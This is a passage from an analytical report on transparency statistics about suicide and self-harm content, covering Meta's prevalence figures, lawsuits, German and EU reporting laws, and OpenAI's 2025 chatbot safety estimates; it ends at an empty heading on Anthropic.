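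The British surveys cover later years and several platforms, so they can't show that Meta's upper limit of 0.05% of views at the end of 2021 was wrong. Even if all of them had covered Instagram in the same week, every figure could have been correct.

### From views to users

If every user sees 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week, and prevalence is 0.05%, the average user sees 1,400 × 0.0005 = 0.7 violating posts a week. The 200 posts and the 0.05% are both assumptions, and the true prevalence may have been much lower.

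How many users see a violating post in a given week depends on how the violating views are spread. If they fall at random, each view has a 0.9995 chance of being harmless, and the chance that all 1,400 are harmless is 0.9995^1,400, or about 0.497. Just over half of users would therefore see at least one violating post that week.

In practice, recommendation systems show people more of what they have already looked at, so the views are likely to be concentrated. To find the share of users affected, divide the average of 0.7 by the number of violating posts that each affected user sees:

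| Pattern of violating views | Users who see at least one in a week |
|---|---|
| Random | 50% |
| 10 per affected user | 7% |
| 70 per affected user | 1% |

Prevalence is 0.05% in all three rows, but in the first row half of all users see self-harm posts briefly, while in the last row one user in a hundred sees them regularly. To distinguish these cases, a survey would have to measure how often people saw such posts, as well as whether they saw any.

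The share of users who see a violating post also depends on how unevenly people use the platform. If half of users see 100 posts a week and the other half see 2,700, the average is still 1,400. With random exposure, about 5% of the light users and 74% of the heavy users would see a violating post, or 39% of all users.

The same arithmetic limits how many users could see a violating post. If prevalence were 0.005%, the average user would see 0.07 violating posts a week, so at most 7% of users could see one that week. If a survey found that 11% of those users had seen self-harm content, the extra four points would need another explanation. People might be scrolling through more posts than assumed, misremembering when they saw something, or counting posts that the rules allow.

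A platform could measure the share of users affected without a survey by labelling everything a random sample of users saw in a week. For 1,000 users, that would take 1.4 million labels, about four times as many as YouTube needs for a quarter's violative view rate. Surveys are much cheaper, although language models that label posts, like Pinterest's, could narrow the difference in cost.

### Permitted content and concentrated exposure

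An average across users can hide one person's heavy exposure to self-harm content, as the 2022 inquest into the death of Molly Russell showed. The inquest examined the Instagram history of Russell, a British 14-year-old who died in 2017. In her last six months, she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts, of which 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Meta's witness said that Instagram's rules had allowed much of the material shown to the court. The coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

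Posts within the rules don't add to prevalence, however many a person sees. Even if all 2,100 posts, about 80 a week, had broken the rules, the published figure would hardly have changed. Suppose each person in a population of 100,000 sees 1,400 posts a week, and for 100 of those people, 80 of the posts break the rules. That makes 8,000 violating views out of 140 million, or 0.006%, so Meta's upper limit of 0.05% would hold with or without them.

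Some evidence suggests that exposure is concentrated among vulnerable children. Revealing Reality's *Suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorders* reports a survey of children's experiences online over one week, in which 18% of those with low wellbeing had seen content that encouraged or promoted self-harm, compared with 3% of those with high wellbeing. The survey can't show what causes this difference. Such content may make children unhappy, unhappy children may look for it, or recommendation systems may respond to what they look at. Whatever the cause, an average over all users would understate the exposure of the children most at risk.

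### The case for prevalence and the limits of surveys

Meta can reasonably defend prevalence as a measure of enforcement, because reviewers apply one written standard, while each survey respondent applies their own. Meta also never presented the figure as a count of people harmed.

Survey answers are also less reliable than they look, because people forget, put events in the wrong week, and disagree about what counts as self-harm content. Those who have had a bad experience may also be more willing to answer. Instagram's research team first found that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and later revised this to 13%. The lower figure is still alarming, but a correction that large is a good reason for companies to publish their methods and any revisions along with their survey results. Revealing Reality acknowledged that its survey could not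 establish exactly what each child had seen, and that the answers were hard to corroborate without platform data.

These weaknesses are a reason to publish both kinds of figure. A survey can pick up distress that the rules don't cover, and a sample of views can show whether rule-breaking posts are part of the cause. If the survey figure rises while prevalence stays flat, the likely explanations are permitted content, more concentrated exposure, or a change in how people answer. Readers who see only prevalence would miss the rise in the survey figure.

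Bejar wanted regulators to make platforms run such surveys and publish the results every quarter, as companies do with their finances. His sample questions asked about the past seven days, and none mentioned suicide or self-harm. He wanted the answers broken down by age and by the part of the service where the harm occurred. He also proposed asking teenagers whether they know what to do when something bad happens and whether doing it helps, with penalties for a company if fewer than 90% say yes.

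### The enforcement reports in court

In 2023, a group of 33 US states sued Meta, alleging in part that its enforcement reports advertised low rates of rule-breaking but left out user survey data that pointed to much higher rates, according to Social Media Today. The states argued that even correctly calculated rates could give a false impression if Meta withheld the survey results.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) allowed much of the case to proceed. It found that state laws on deceptive practices covered the alleged campaign to mislead the public about risks to minors. It also held that Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from many claims over what their users post, placed a fairly significant limit on the states' case.

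Meta then asked the court to reject the claims without a trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The states had alleged that more than a hundred statements were deceptive, including one from 2021 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the company's reporting on the prevalence of harmful content a "model".

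Meta argued that this was an opinion protected by the First Amendment. The judge replied that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and that a jury would have to decide whether Zuckerberg's statement was commercial speech. Her reasoning concerned Meta's interest in reassuring consumers and improving its image. She did not examine how Meta calculated prevalence or whether its reports should have included survey data.

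The two sides also disagreed about what counts as deception. The states said some of their laws cover statements that are merely likely to mislead, while Meta said the states had to prove the statements false. The judge did not settle this, because she found enough evidence that the statements about addiction were false to send those claims to trial. The answer could have been decisive for the statements about prevalence, because EY had concluded that Meta calculated its figures fairly. The states would therefore have had a much easier case under a law that forbids misleading omissions than under one that requires a false statement.

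Several of Meta's other defenses bear on transparency reports. The company argued that some of its statements, including those on its website, were not aimed at persuading consumers to use its platforms. The judge left that question for trial. An expert for the states had argued that people are especially likely to rely on what a company tells them about safety when the product is highly technical and the company knows far more than they do. Meta also claimed immunity for statements to government bodies, including the coroner's court in the Russell inquest. The judge rejected this because the states had evidence that Meta had spread these statements to the public in its messaging campaigns.

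In July the judge ruled that four states could present evidence of false statements about content moderation, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026). Meta had also tried to exclude its internal studies on the risks of its platforms, but she considered them relevant to whether the statements were false and whether Meta knew they were. She allowed the company to submit a narrower request. Meta said it strongly disagreed with the allegations and that the evidence would show its commitment to supporting young people, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta Loses Bid to Dismiss States’ Claims That Facebook, Instagram Addict Children* (2026).

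The trial began in August 2026 but never reached a verdict, because less than ten days later Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. The federal case therefore established that a jury could consider whether Meta had misled the public about its moderation. It did not determine whether the enforcement reports were misleading.

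Other cases continue, including claims by individuals and school districts. Tech Policy Press, which published Bansal and Hendrix's article, also reported that a New Mexico court ordered Meta that month to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people.

The settlement gives an outsider more access than Facebook's earlier reviewers had. An independent auditor can see raw data, internal documents and staff communications, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. The auditor's task is to check whether Meta makes the agreed changes, such as limiting teenagers' use at night, rather than to check the prevalence figures. Most of the auditor's recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed the independent check but expected that the states would have to keep the audit reports confidential, in which case parents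 would be unlikely to see the data. Bejar, who had testified at the trial, said the level of harm "must be independently measured" and should reflect what young people experience.

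## Platform reports required by law, 2018 to 2026

Germany was one of the first countries to legally require platforms to report on content moderation. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. It applied to social networks with more than two million users and covered 22 existing crimes, including defamation and incitement to hatred. A network had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint or risk a fine of up to €50 million. If it received more than 100 complaints a year, it also had to publish a report every six months.

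The reports had to give the number of complaints and the number that led to removal, broken down by the reason for the complaint. These are activity counts, much like the ones platforms already published voluntarily. None of the crimes on the list concerned suicide or self-harm content, so the law produced no figures on it. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, compared the complaints that the three largest platforms reported:

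| | First half of 2018 | Second half of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 256,462 |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 250,957 |
| Facebook | 886 | 500 |

Facebook had the most users and by far the fewest complaints. Heldt traced the gap to the design of the complaint forms. Twitter and YouTube had added a NetzDG option to their existing menus for reporting posts. Facebook's menu offered only categories from its own rules, such as hate speech or self-harm. To complain under the law, a user had to find a separate form through a link next to the company's legal notice. The form included a warning that false statements could be punishable.

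The removal figures had a similar weakness. All three platforms checked each complaint against their own rules first, and considered German law only if the post complied with those rules. Heldt could not tell how many of the posts removed under platform rules were also illegal, which the lawmakers had wanted to know.

### The fine on Facebook

In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over its first report. The law allowed up to €5 million for an inaccurate or incomplete report, according to Drabiniok (2019), in *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*. The office found that Facebook had left out complaints about illegal posts made through its ordinary menu, which people often used because the special form was hard to find. It based this finding partly on discrepancies between the first report and Facebook's voluntary enforcement report. The office also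 criticized Facebook's account of how it handled complaints and what it told the people who made them. Facebook considered an appeal and said the law was unclear, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019).

In late 2020, Facebook began putting a link to its NetzDG complaint form beside each post, and by the first half of 2021 everyone in Germany had the link. Facebook received 77,671 complaints in those six months (*NetzDG Transparenzbericht Juli 2021*), compared with 674 in the first half of 2019 (*NetzDG* report, 2019). Illegal speech may also have increased, but almost certainly not 115-fold, so most of the rise must have come from the new link.

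By the end of May 2020, the Federal Office of Justice had opened about 1,440 proceedings under the law but imposed only one fine, which was not yet final, according to a document from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament.

Later reports also had to explain how platforms examined the results of automated detection. In its *NetzDG Transparency Report July 2022*, Facebook said it tested a new tool by first having it only log what it would have deleted, after which human reviewers worked out its accuracy. Facebook added that technology was often more accurate than people, but that section of the report gave no accuracy rate for any tool.

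### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union went much further with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Three of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 15** requires regular reports on content moderation. They must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools.
- **Article 24** requires platforms to send the reasons for each moderation decision to a public database run by the European Commission.
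- **Article 42** adds duties for platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. They must report every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

The largest platforms must also describe their moderators' qualifications and language skills, as Drolsbach and Pröllochs note in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023).

Earlier reports gave totals, whereas each record in the database describes one decision: the type of content, the rule it broke, the restriction, the dates, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. The records leave out the content, so outsiders can count decisions but can't judge whether they were right.

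### Audits of the database

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 131 million records of platform decisions from ten days in November 2023. Platforms based 99.8% of the decisions on their own terms of service and 0.2% on the law. Google Shopping submitted more than half of the records.

The explanations were mostly boilerplate. Platforms could use thousands of characters to describe the facts behind a decision, but Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences for all their records, one for content and one for accounts, and both stated only that the item violated the terms of use. Only eight of the 33 fields that describe a decision were mandatory in all cases. Kaushal and colleagues concluded that the design left platforms a lot of discretion.

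In these data, Pinterest cited "self-injury and harmful behavior" for 1.9% of the decisions it made under its own terms, or roughly 95,000 in ten days. This figure is only a count of activity.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, studied all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the records with the reports that the same companies had published under Article 15. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies:

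| | X's own report (54 days) | X's database records (100 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | about 2.05 million | 466,400 |
| Use of automation | 36.5% of actions on content, 74.3% of those on accounts | none |
| Main target | accounts, mostly for manipulation and spam | "synthetic media" (99.8%) |

X's records also implied that the company had acted on every item the day it was posted, without any automation. The researchers considered this very implausible.

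Other mismatches probably came from different definitions. Facebook said in its report that it had removed 94% of the content automatically, but none of its database records described a fully automated decision. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have chosen "partially automated" because its staff check the accuracy of its tools. Snapchat attributed a few hundred records to "trusted flaggers" before any organization held that official status under the DSA. It had apparently confused the status with its own older program of the same name.

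The law made these audits possible, since nobody could have cross-checked the voluntary reports in this way. A mismatch shows that at least one record is wrong or that the two use different definitions, but not which figure to believe.

### The first reports on common templates

Early DSA reports were hard to compare. Their structures differed, and many platforms did not explain their methods clearly, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025). The Commission responded with Implementing Regulation 2024/2835, which requires common templates and machine-readable files. The templates have fields for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals, and for the method behind each figure. The first reports to use the templates covered the second half of 2025.

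Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the reports of the same eight platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* and found problems in all of them. YouTube, for example, reported about 30 million actions it had taken on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database held only 170,000. X sent no records on 52 days of the six-month period.

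The table shows the error rates the platforms reported. The last column is a calculation from the other three, explained below.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
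| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

Accuracy is the share of all items that the system handles correctly, including harmless items that it leaves alone, so it is close to 100% whenever violations are rare. Facebook's system missed almost half of the violations, but its accuracy still rounds to 100%. Similarly, if one chatbot conversation in 1,000 is at-risk, a classifier that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate.

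Taken together, the accuracy, precision and recall figures suggest that TikTok and YouTube tested their systems on very different sets of items. The gap in recall, 94% for TikTok and almost zero for YouTube, may therefore not show that TikTok's system is better at catching violations. If TikTok calculated all three figures from one set of 1,000 items, an accuracy of 91.8% means 82 mistakes. Given its precision and recall, those would be about 22 wrongful removals and 60 missed violations. The system would have correctly removed about 904 items and correctly left up only 14, so about 964 of the 1,000 items would have broken the rules.

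TikTok's users surely don't break the rules in 96% of their videos, so the company probably used a set of videos that someone had already flagged or removed. In that case, its recall excludes violations that nobody noticed, the same flaw that makes the proactive rate misleading. YouTube's figures for user content imply that about 1% of items broke the rules, so its set may have been closer to everything people posted. YouTube may also have counted a video as missed if software flagged it but a person decided to remove it. In the 2023 audit, this was the most common combination in YouTube's records.

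Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These figures can't all come from the same sample, because that precision and recall would make accuracy at least about 89%. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries or used separate samples.

The breakdown by language also failed. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of content. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci recommend that the Commission define terms more precisely and have software check every file before publication. Such checks could catch a wrong language code or three contradictory figures, but not a badly chosen sample.

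### What complaints can prove

Three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the DSA never defines accuracy. A platform could estimate it by having reviewers label a random sample, or it could report the share of decisions that users did not successfully appeal. The second method takes almost no work, but the platform could then raise its reported accuracy simply by rejecting more appeals.

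Appeals and user reports can still set limits on the true error rate. If a platform makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal because they were wrong, at least 4.7% of the removals were mistakes. This minimum holds even though people who appeal are unrepresentative, because unreported mistakes can only raise the total. A platform that had promised an error rate of 3% would have broken its promise. The minimum would be lower if the platform also restored posts for other reasons, such as goodwill or new evidence, but more than a third of the reversals would have to be of that kind for the error rate to be 3% or less.

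Users contested about 165 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. The DSA doesn't require platforms to announce an accuracy target in advance, so there is no target to check their results against. Agarwal and colleagues propose adding this requirement. They acknowledge that a company might choose an easy target, and suggest requiring it to publish the one it uses internally.

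The same method gives an upper limit on recall, which matters more for suicide risk. Suppose a chatbot company correctly flags 10,000 at-risk conversations in a year, and later confirms another 1,000 that its system missed, after complaints from users or families. Its recall can't be higher than 10,000 out of 11,000, or 91%. It could be far lower, because most misses in private conversations will never be discovered. This check can show that a reported recall figure is too high, but it can't confirm that the figure is accurate.

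### Targeted questions

Australia took a different approach from the EU. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can send a company a legal notice with detailed questions about one kind of harm. eSafety sent the first notices in August 2022, asking companies including Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Snap how they dealt with child sexual abuse. It published a summary of their answers that December, and they were unusually concrete. Snap said it took four minutes on average to respond to a user's report, and Microsoft said it took two days.

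Regulators can also use targeted questions to learn things that no template covers. In response to a 2023 notice on online hate, X told eSafety that it had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% worldwide since Elon Musk bought the company. It also took 20% longer to respond to reports of hateful posts.

A specific question also makes an evasive answer easier to spot. In October 2023 eSafety fined X A$610,500 for leaving some questions about child sexual abuse blank, including one about how long it took to respond to reports, and for answering others incompletely or inaccurately. eSafety also formally warned Google for giving generic answers and for combining figures when asked about individual services. X argued that it did not have to answer because eSafety had sent the notice to Twitter, which no longer existed after a merger. The Federal Court of Australia rejected this argument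 in 2024, and X lost an appeal in 2025.

Readers can't compare companies or follow a trend if the regulator asks each company different questions or changes its questions every year. The answers also come from the companies themselves, and outsiders usually can't check them.

The United Kingdom combines the two approaches. Its Online Safety Act 2023 requires the regulator, Ofcom, to send an annual transparency notice to each of the largest or highest-risk services. Ofcom decides what each service must publish. Its 2025 guidance envisages some core questions that stay the same each year and others on changing themes. A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom couldn't send the first notices until there was an official register of the services covered, which it postponed to 2026 after a legal challenge from the foundation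 that runs Wikipedia.

### What to ask for, and at what cost

Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford and former Google lawyer, supports transparency, but wrote in *Some Humility About Transparency* (2021) that almost nobody, herself included, had a clear list of the information that mattered most. She urged researchers and advocates to set priorities and weigh the trade-offs before lawmakers acted. Every figure takes staff time to collect, which is a greater burden for a small platform than for Meta, and more detailed data can put users' privacy at risk.

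Keller later argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that laws such as the DSA push companies to treat decisions about speech like financial compliance, with standard procedures that auditors can track. Platforms then have a reason to prefer rules that are easy to count and apply, even if more careful judgment would serve users better.

This concern is especially serious for suicide. A company can count how often its chatbot shows a hotline number much more easily than how often it responds attentively. If the law requires only the hotline count, the company may make its report look better by adding hotline notices to conversations where they do no good.

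The results of the DSA support part of Keller's argument. Platforms filed hundreds of millions of records, many of them containing the same few sentences. But some of the most useful requirements required little work. Explaining which items a recall figure covers, for example, would take a paragraph.

### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a reporting duty can also violate the First Amendment. California's 2022 law AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation and harassment, and how many posts they had flagged and acted on in each. X sued to block the law.

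US courts are fairly lenient toward laws that require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. A federal judge applied that standard in 2023 and refused to block AB 587, reasoning that the reports would merely describe a company's existing policies. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that the category reports were not commercial speech, because they would force companies to take a position on politically contested questions, such as what counts as extremism. It therefore applied a much stricter test, found that the state would probably fail it, and ordered the lower court to block those provisions. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

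The lower court gave the best reply, which is that AB 587 did not tell companies what to prohibit, and that a company without a policy on extremism could have said so. In 2022, a different appeals court accepted most of Florida's general disclosure rules for platforms but blocked a requirement to explain every removal to the user. The Supreme Court later set that decision aside for other reasons, so the law remains unsettled.

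The Ninth Circuit left some reporting duties open. It suggested that California could have asked companies whether they moderated certain categories without making them define those categories, or could have asked for a sample of removed posts without the reasons for removal. The first suggestion would avoid the constitutional problem, but figures without definitions can't be compared.

Suicide risk is less politically contested than extremism, and clinicians already have scales for it. A state that requires companies to report the number of "harmful" answers would probably face a stronger legal challenge than one that requires the number of crisis referrals, because companies would have to judge their own speech rather than report a fact about a commercial product. The safest course is to write a clinical definition into the law, so that companies can report how many conversations meet the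 definition without endorsing it.

### Lessons for other reporting duties

The German and European laws made platforms publish more, but the figures they published were often no easier to compare than voluntary ones. The US states that will soon require reports from chatbot companies can avoid some of the same mistakes.

A law should specify how cases enter the count, because a chatbot company that hides its complaint form would appear to have fewer problems, as Facebook did in 2018. Companies should at least have to say where the form appears and publish any changes to it alongside the figures.

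The law should require companies to report the four counts used to calculate error rates: correct flags, false alarms, misses, and conversations that the system correctly left unflagged. Readers could then calculate precision, recall and specificity. They would also see at once whether a company had tested its classifier on a random sample of conversations or on a set in which nearly everyone was at risk. The DSA templates require percentages instead, so readers have to infer from them which kind of sample the company used.

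A second record of the same events also helps people check a report. The Federal Office of Justice used Facebook's voluntary report to challenge its legally required one, and researchers used the EU database to challenge the platforms' reports. A chatbot company could report its crisis referrals as both a yearly total and daily counts, but if both came from the same faulty log, they would match and still be wrong. The second record is more useful if another organization keeps it, such as a helpline that counts the contacts it receives through a chatbot's link.

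Finally, a regulator needs the power to ask follow-up questions and to penalize a company that doesn't answer them. A fixed set of figures can show that referrals fell by half in a year, but not whether the company changed its classifier, its definition of risk or the design of its banner.

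## The first figures from AI companies, 2025 to 2026

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI voluntarily published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicide risk, along with several measures of how well the chatbot responds. The company had updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, and it presented the figures as evidence that the new version did better. They measure different things and don't share a baseline:

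| Figure | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | Weekly users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | No earlier figure |
| 0.05% | Messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | No earlier figure |
| 65% fewer | Failing responses in production traffic | GPT-5, August version |
| 91% | Acceptable answers in more than 1,000 hard test conversations | 77% for the previous GPT-5 |
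| 52% fewer | Answers that clinicians judged undesirable | GPT-4o, an older model |
| Over 95% | "Reliability" in long, hard test conversations | No earlier score |
| 71–77% | How often clinicians agreed about an answer | Not applicable |

### How many users show signs of risk

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 0.15% of them is about 1.2 million people. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) described them as people whose conversations indicate they are considering suicide.

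That description fits a wider group than the one OpenAI counted. Planning and intent are at the top of the C-SSRS scale, so the count probably leaves out people who wish to be dead but have no plan, and people who only hint at suicide. More than 1.2 million people probably tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts of any kind. But the estimate may also include false alarms. OpenAI did not publish its system's precision or recall, or say whether it had corrected the estimate for errors. It also gave no sample size, margin of error, or breakdown by age or country.

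The figure for messages uses a broader definition that includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without intent, so readers can't combine the two figures to work out how many such messages a person at risk sends. As worded, neither figure covers self-injury without suicidal intent.

A weekly share also doesn't show how many people have these signs over a longer period. If the user base stayed the same, the yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week, and 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if different people did each week. OpenAI could narrow that range considerably by publishing a monthly figure as well.

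The post gave similar estimates for two other problems. About 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one category, so the share with at least one of the three problems could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%. The figures on psychosis, mania and suicidal intent were OpenAI's own estimates, from what the company called an initial analysis, but Fortune (2025) attributed them to an audit of OpenAI by the medical journal BMJ.

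*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) says that OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users by June 2026. Multiplying 900 million by 0.15% gives 1.35 million people, but the additional 150,000 come entirely from growth in users. The 0.15% figure dates from October 2025, and the share may have risen or fallen since then.

### A reduction without a starting rate

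The 65% fall in failing responses is the OpenAI figure most relevant to users' safety, because it is based on real conversations. OpenAI judges responses against detailed internal guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe what sensitive conversations look like and how ChatGPT should respond. A response fails if it does not "fully comply" with them, so an answer that expresses sympathy but omits a hotline might count the same as one that gives dangerous information.

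OpenAI published neither the old failure rate nor the new one. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant response a week, 42,000 responses a week would still fail in the first case and 4,200 in the second. The company must have had both rates to calculate the fall, so it could have published them without collecting more data.

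The reduction also can't be credited to the new model alone, because OpenAI attributed it to the model and additional safeguards together. The company had recently begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models and had expanded access to hotlines. Users only need the whole system to work, but another company could not tell from the figure which change to copy.

OpenAI can measure failures only in the conversations it identifies as at-risk. If its system misses a hint about suicide, the chatbot may miss it too, and that failure would not be counted. The Ash audit found such cases by searching unflagged conversations, but OpenAI published no similar search with its figures.

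### Scores on hard tests

Because at-risk conversations are rare, OpenAI also relies on offline evaluations. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader rated 91% of the new model's answers acceptable, up from 77%. OpenAI had chosen examples that were especially likely to produce bad answers, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

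Some readers mistook the remaining 9% for the failure rate in real conversations. ABC7 Bay Area wrote that OpenAI trains its tools to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines but admits that "this doesn't happen 9% of the time". The 9% comes from conversations that OpenAI selected for their difficulty, so the real rate is probably much lower, although OpenAI hasn't published it. A failure also doesn't necessarily mean that the answer left out a helpline, because the test covers several safety conditions.

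A second document from the same day complicates the comparison with the earlier model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives separate scores for two kinds of self-harm test. (A system card is a document in which a company describes a model's risks and test results.) These scores are the share of answers that did not contain content OpenAI prohibits, as judged by a language model:

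| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |

The last two rows closely match the blog post, where scores rose from 27% to 92% for mental health and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance, but the self-harm rows do not. The post's 91% for the new model could be an average of 93.3% and 89.0%, but its 77% for the old model is lower than both 87.4% and 80.5%, so it cannot be an average of them. The post's figures must come from a different test, scoring rule or earlier version of GPT-5. The new model did better in both documents, but self-harm failures fell by 47% and 44% on the system card's two tests, compared with 61% in the post.

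OpenAI's choice of test cases probably also makes newer models look better than they are. According to the addendum, the company used cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Such a test shows whether a new model has overcome the old one's weaknesses, but it is less likely to reveal weaknesses that only the new model has.

The figure for long conversations is the vaguest. OpenAI wrote that its latest models maintained "over 95% reliability" in a new set of long conversations, which it based on real scenarios and selected for a high likelihood of failure. OpenAI did not give the number of conversations, their length, or a definition of reliability. If 95% is the share of whole conversations without a failure, one in 20 contains a failure. If it is the share of individual answers without a failure, and failures are independent of each other, a conversation with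 20 risky messages has only a 36% chance (0.95^20) of having no failures.

The two sets contain different conversations, and OpenAI may have scored them differently, so the gap between 95% and 91% also doesn't mean that ChatGPT handles long conversations better than others.

### What the clinicians agreed on

OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate answers from the new model and from GPT-4o to difficult messages about self-harm and suicide. They rated 52% fewer of the new model's answers as undesirable. OpenAI reported a sample size of 630, which is almost certainly the number of answers, because the samples for the three topics add up to 1,814 and OpenAI said the experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses.

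The underlying rates are missing here too, so readers can't tell how precise the 52% is. If half of the 630 answers came from each model and the experts rejected 40% of GPT-4o's, the margin of error would put the true reduction between about 37% and 63%. If they rejected only 10%, the range would be about 15% to 74%. The 52% is also hard to compare with the 65% fall in production traffic, because it is relative to GPT-4o and the 65% is relative to a later model.

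The experts often disagreed. Two clinicians reached the same verdict on an answer 71–77% of the time across mental health, emotional reliance and suicide. OpenAI called this fair agreement and did not give a separate figure for suicide. It deserves credit for publishing the range, because the disagreement weakens every other score that relies on a judgment about what a good answer is.

Raw agreement can look better than it is, because two people who judged at random would often agree too. If clinicians approve half of all answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they approve 80%, they would agree by chance on 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), so an actual agreement of 71% would be barely better than chance. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

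| Share of answers approved | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

OpenAI did not publish the share of answers the clinicians approved, so the true kappa could be in either row or outside both. Disagreement among the clinicians doesn't undermine the finding that the new model improved. If it is random, it tends to make two models look more alike than they are. It is a bigger problem for a score like 91%, which might have been noticeably different if the automated grader had followed other clinicians' judgment.

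The clinicians who did the grading belong to OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a group of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, some of whom wrote ideal answers for ChatGPT or advised on its approach. OpenAI called the graders independent, but Georgetown Law (2025) replied that it was unclear how independent the network's members were, or whether they could influence the company if their advice conflicted with its commercial goals.

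### Calls for regular publication

OpenAI warned that its estimates may "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behavior change, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. A figure below 0.15% next year could therefore reflect a narrower definition rather than greater safety.

Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, called on the company to publish its mental health figures regularly. In Georgetown Law's article, three former US consumer protection officials also criticized the lack of a publication schedule and a detailed method. They dismissed the post as one of the industry's "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics" and asked for consistent criteria and data over time, so the public could see whether harms were declining. They asked why OpenAI had left out other conditions, such as substance abuse.

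OpenAI did not commit to a schedule in the post, but it published more data in November 2025, when its system card for GPT-5.1 included early measurements on self-harm and suicide from production traffic alongside its offline evaluations. OpenAI explained that production measurements can show how common a risk is and detect changes in users' behavior. The offline evaluations test something closer to a worst case, typically using very long conversations in which an earlier model has already given bad answers.

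The card also reported that the version of GPT-5.1 that reasons at length before answering did worse than its predecessor on self-harm prompts that included images. OpenAI said it was working on improvements. Publishing only an overall score, or only the results of text tests, could have hidden this decline.

Some outside evidence also suggests that OpenAI's models had improved. A New York Times investigation posted on the MIT Media Lab's website reported that a Media Lab research group found the newer model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. The group had earlier worked with OpenAI.

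### Anthropic's test results

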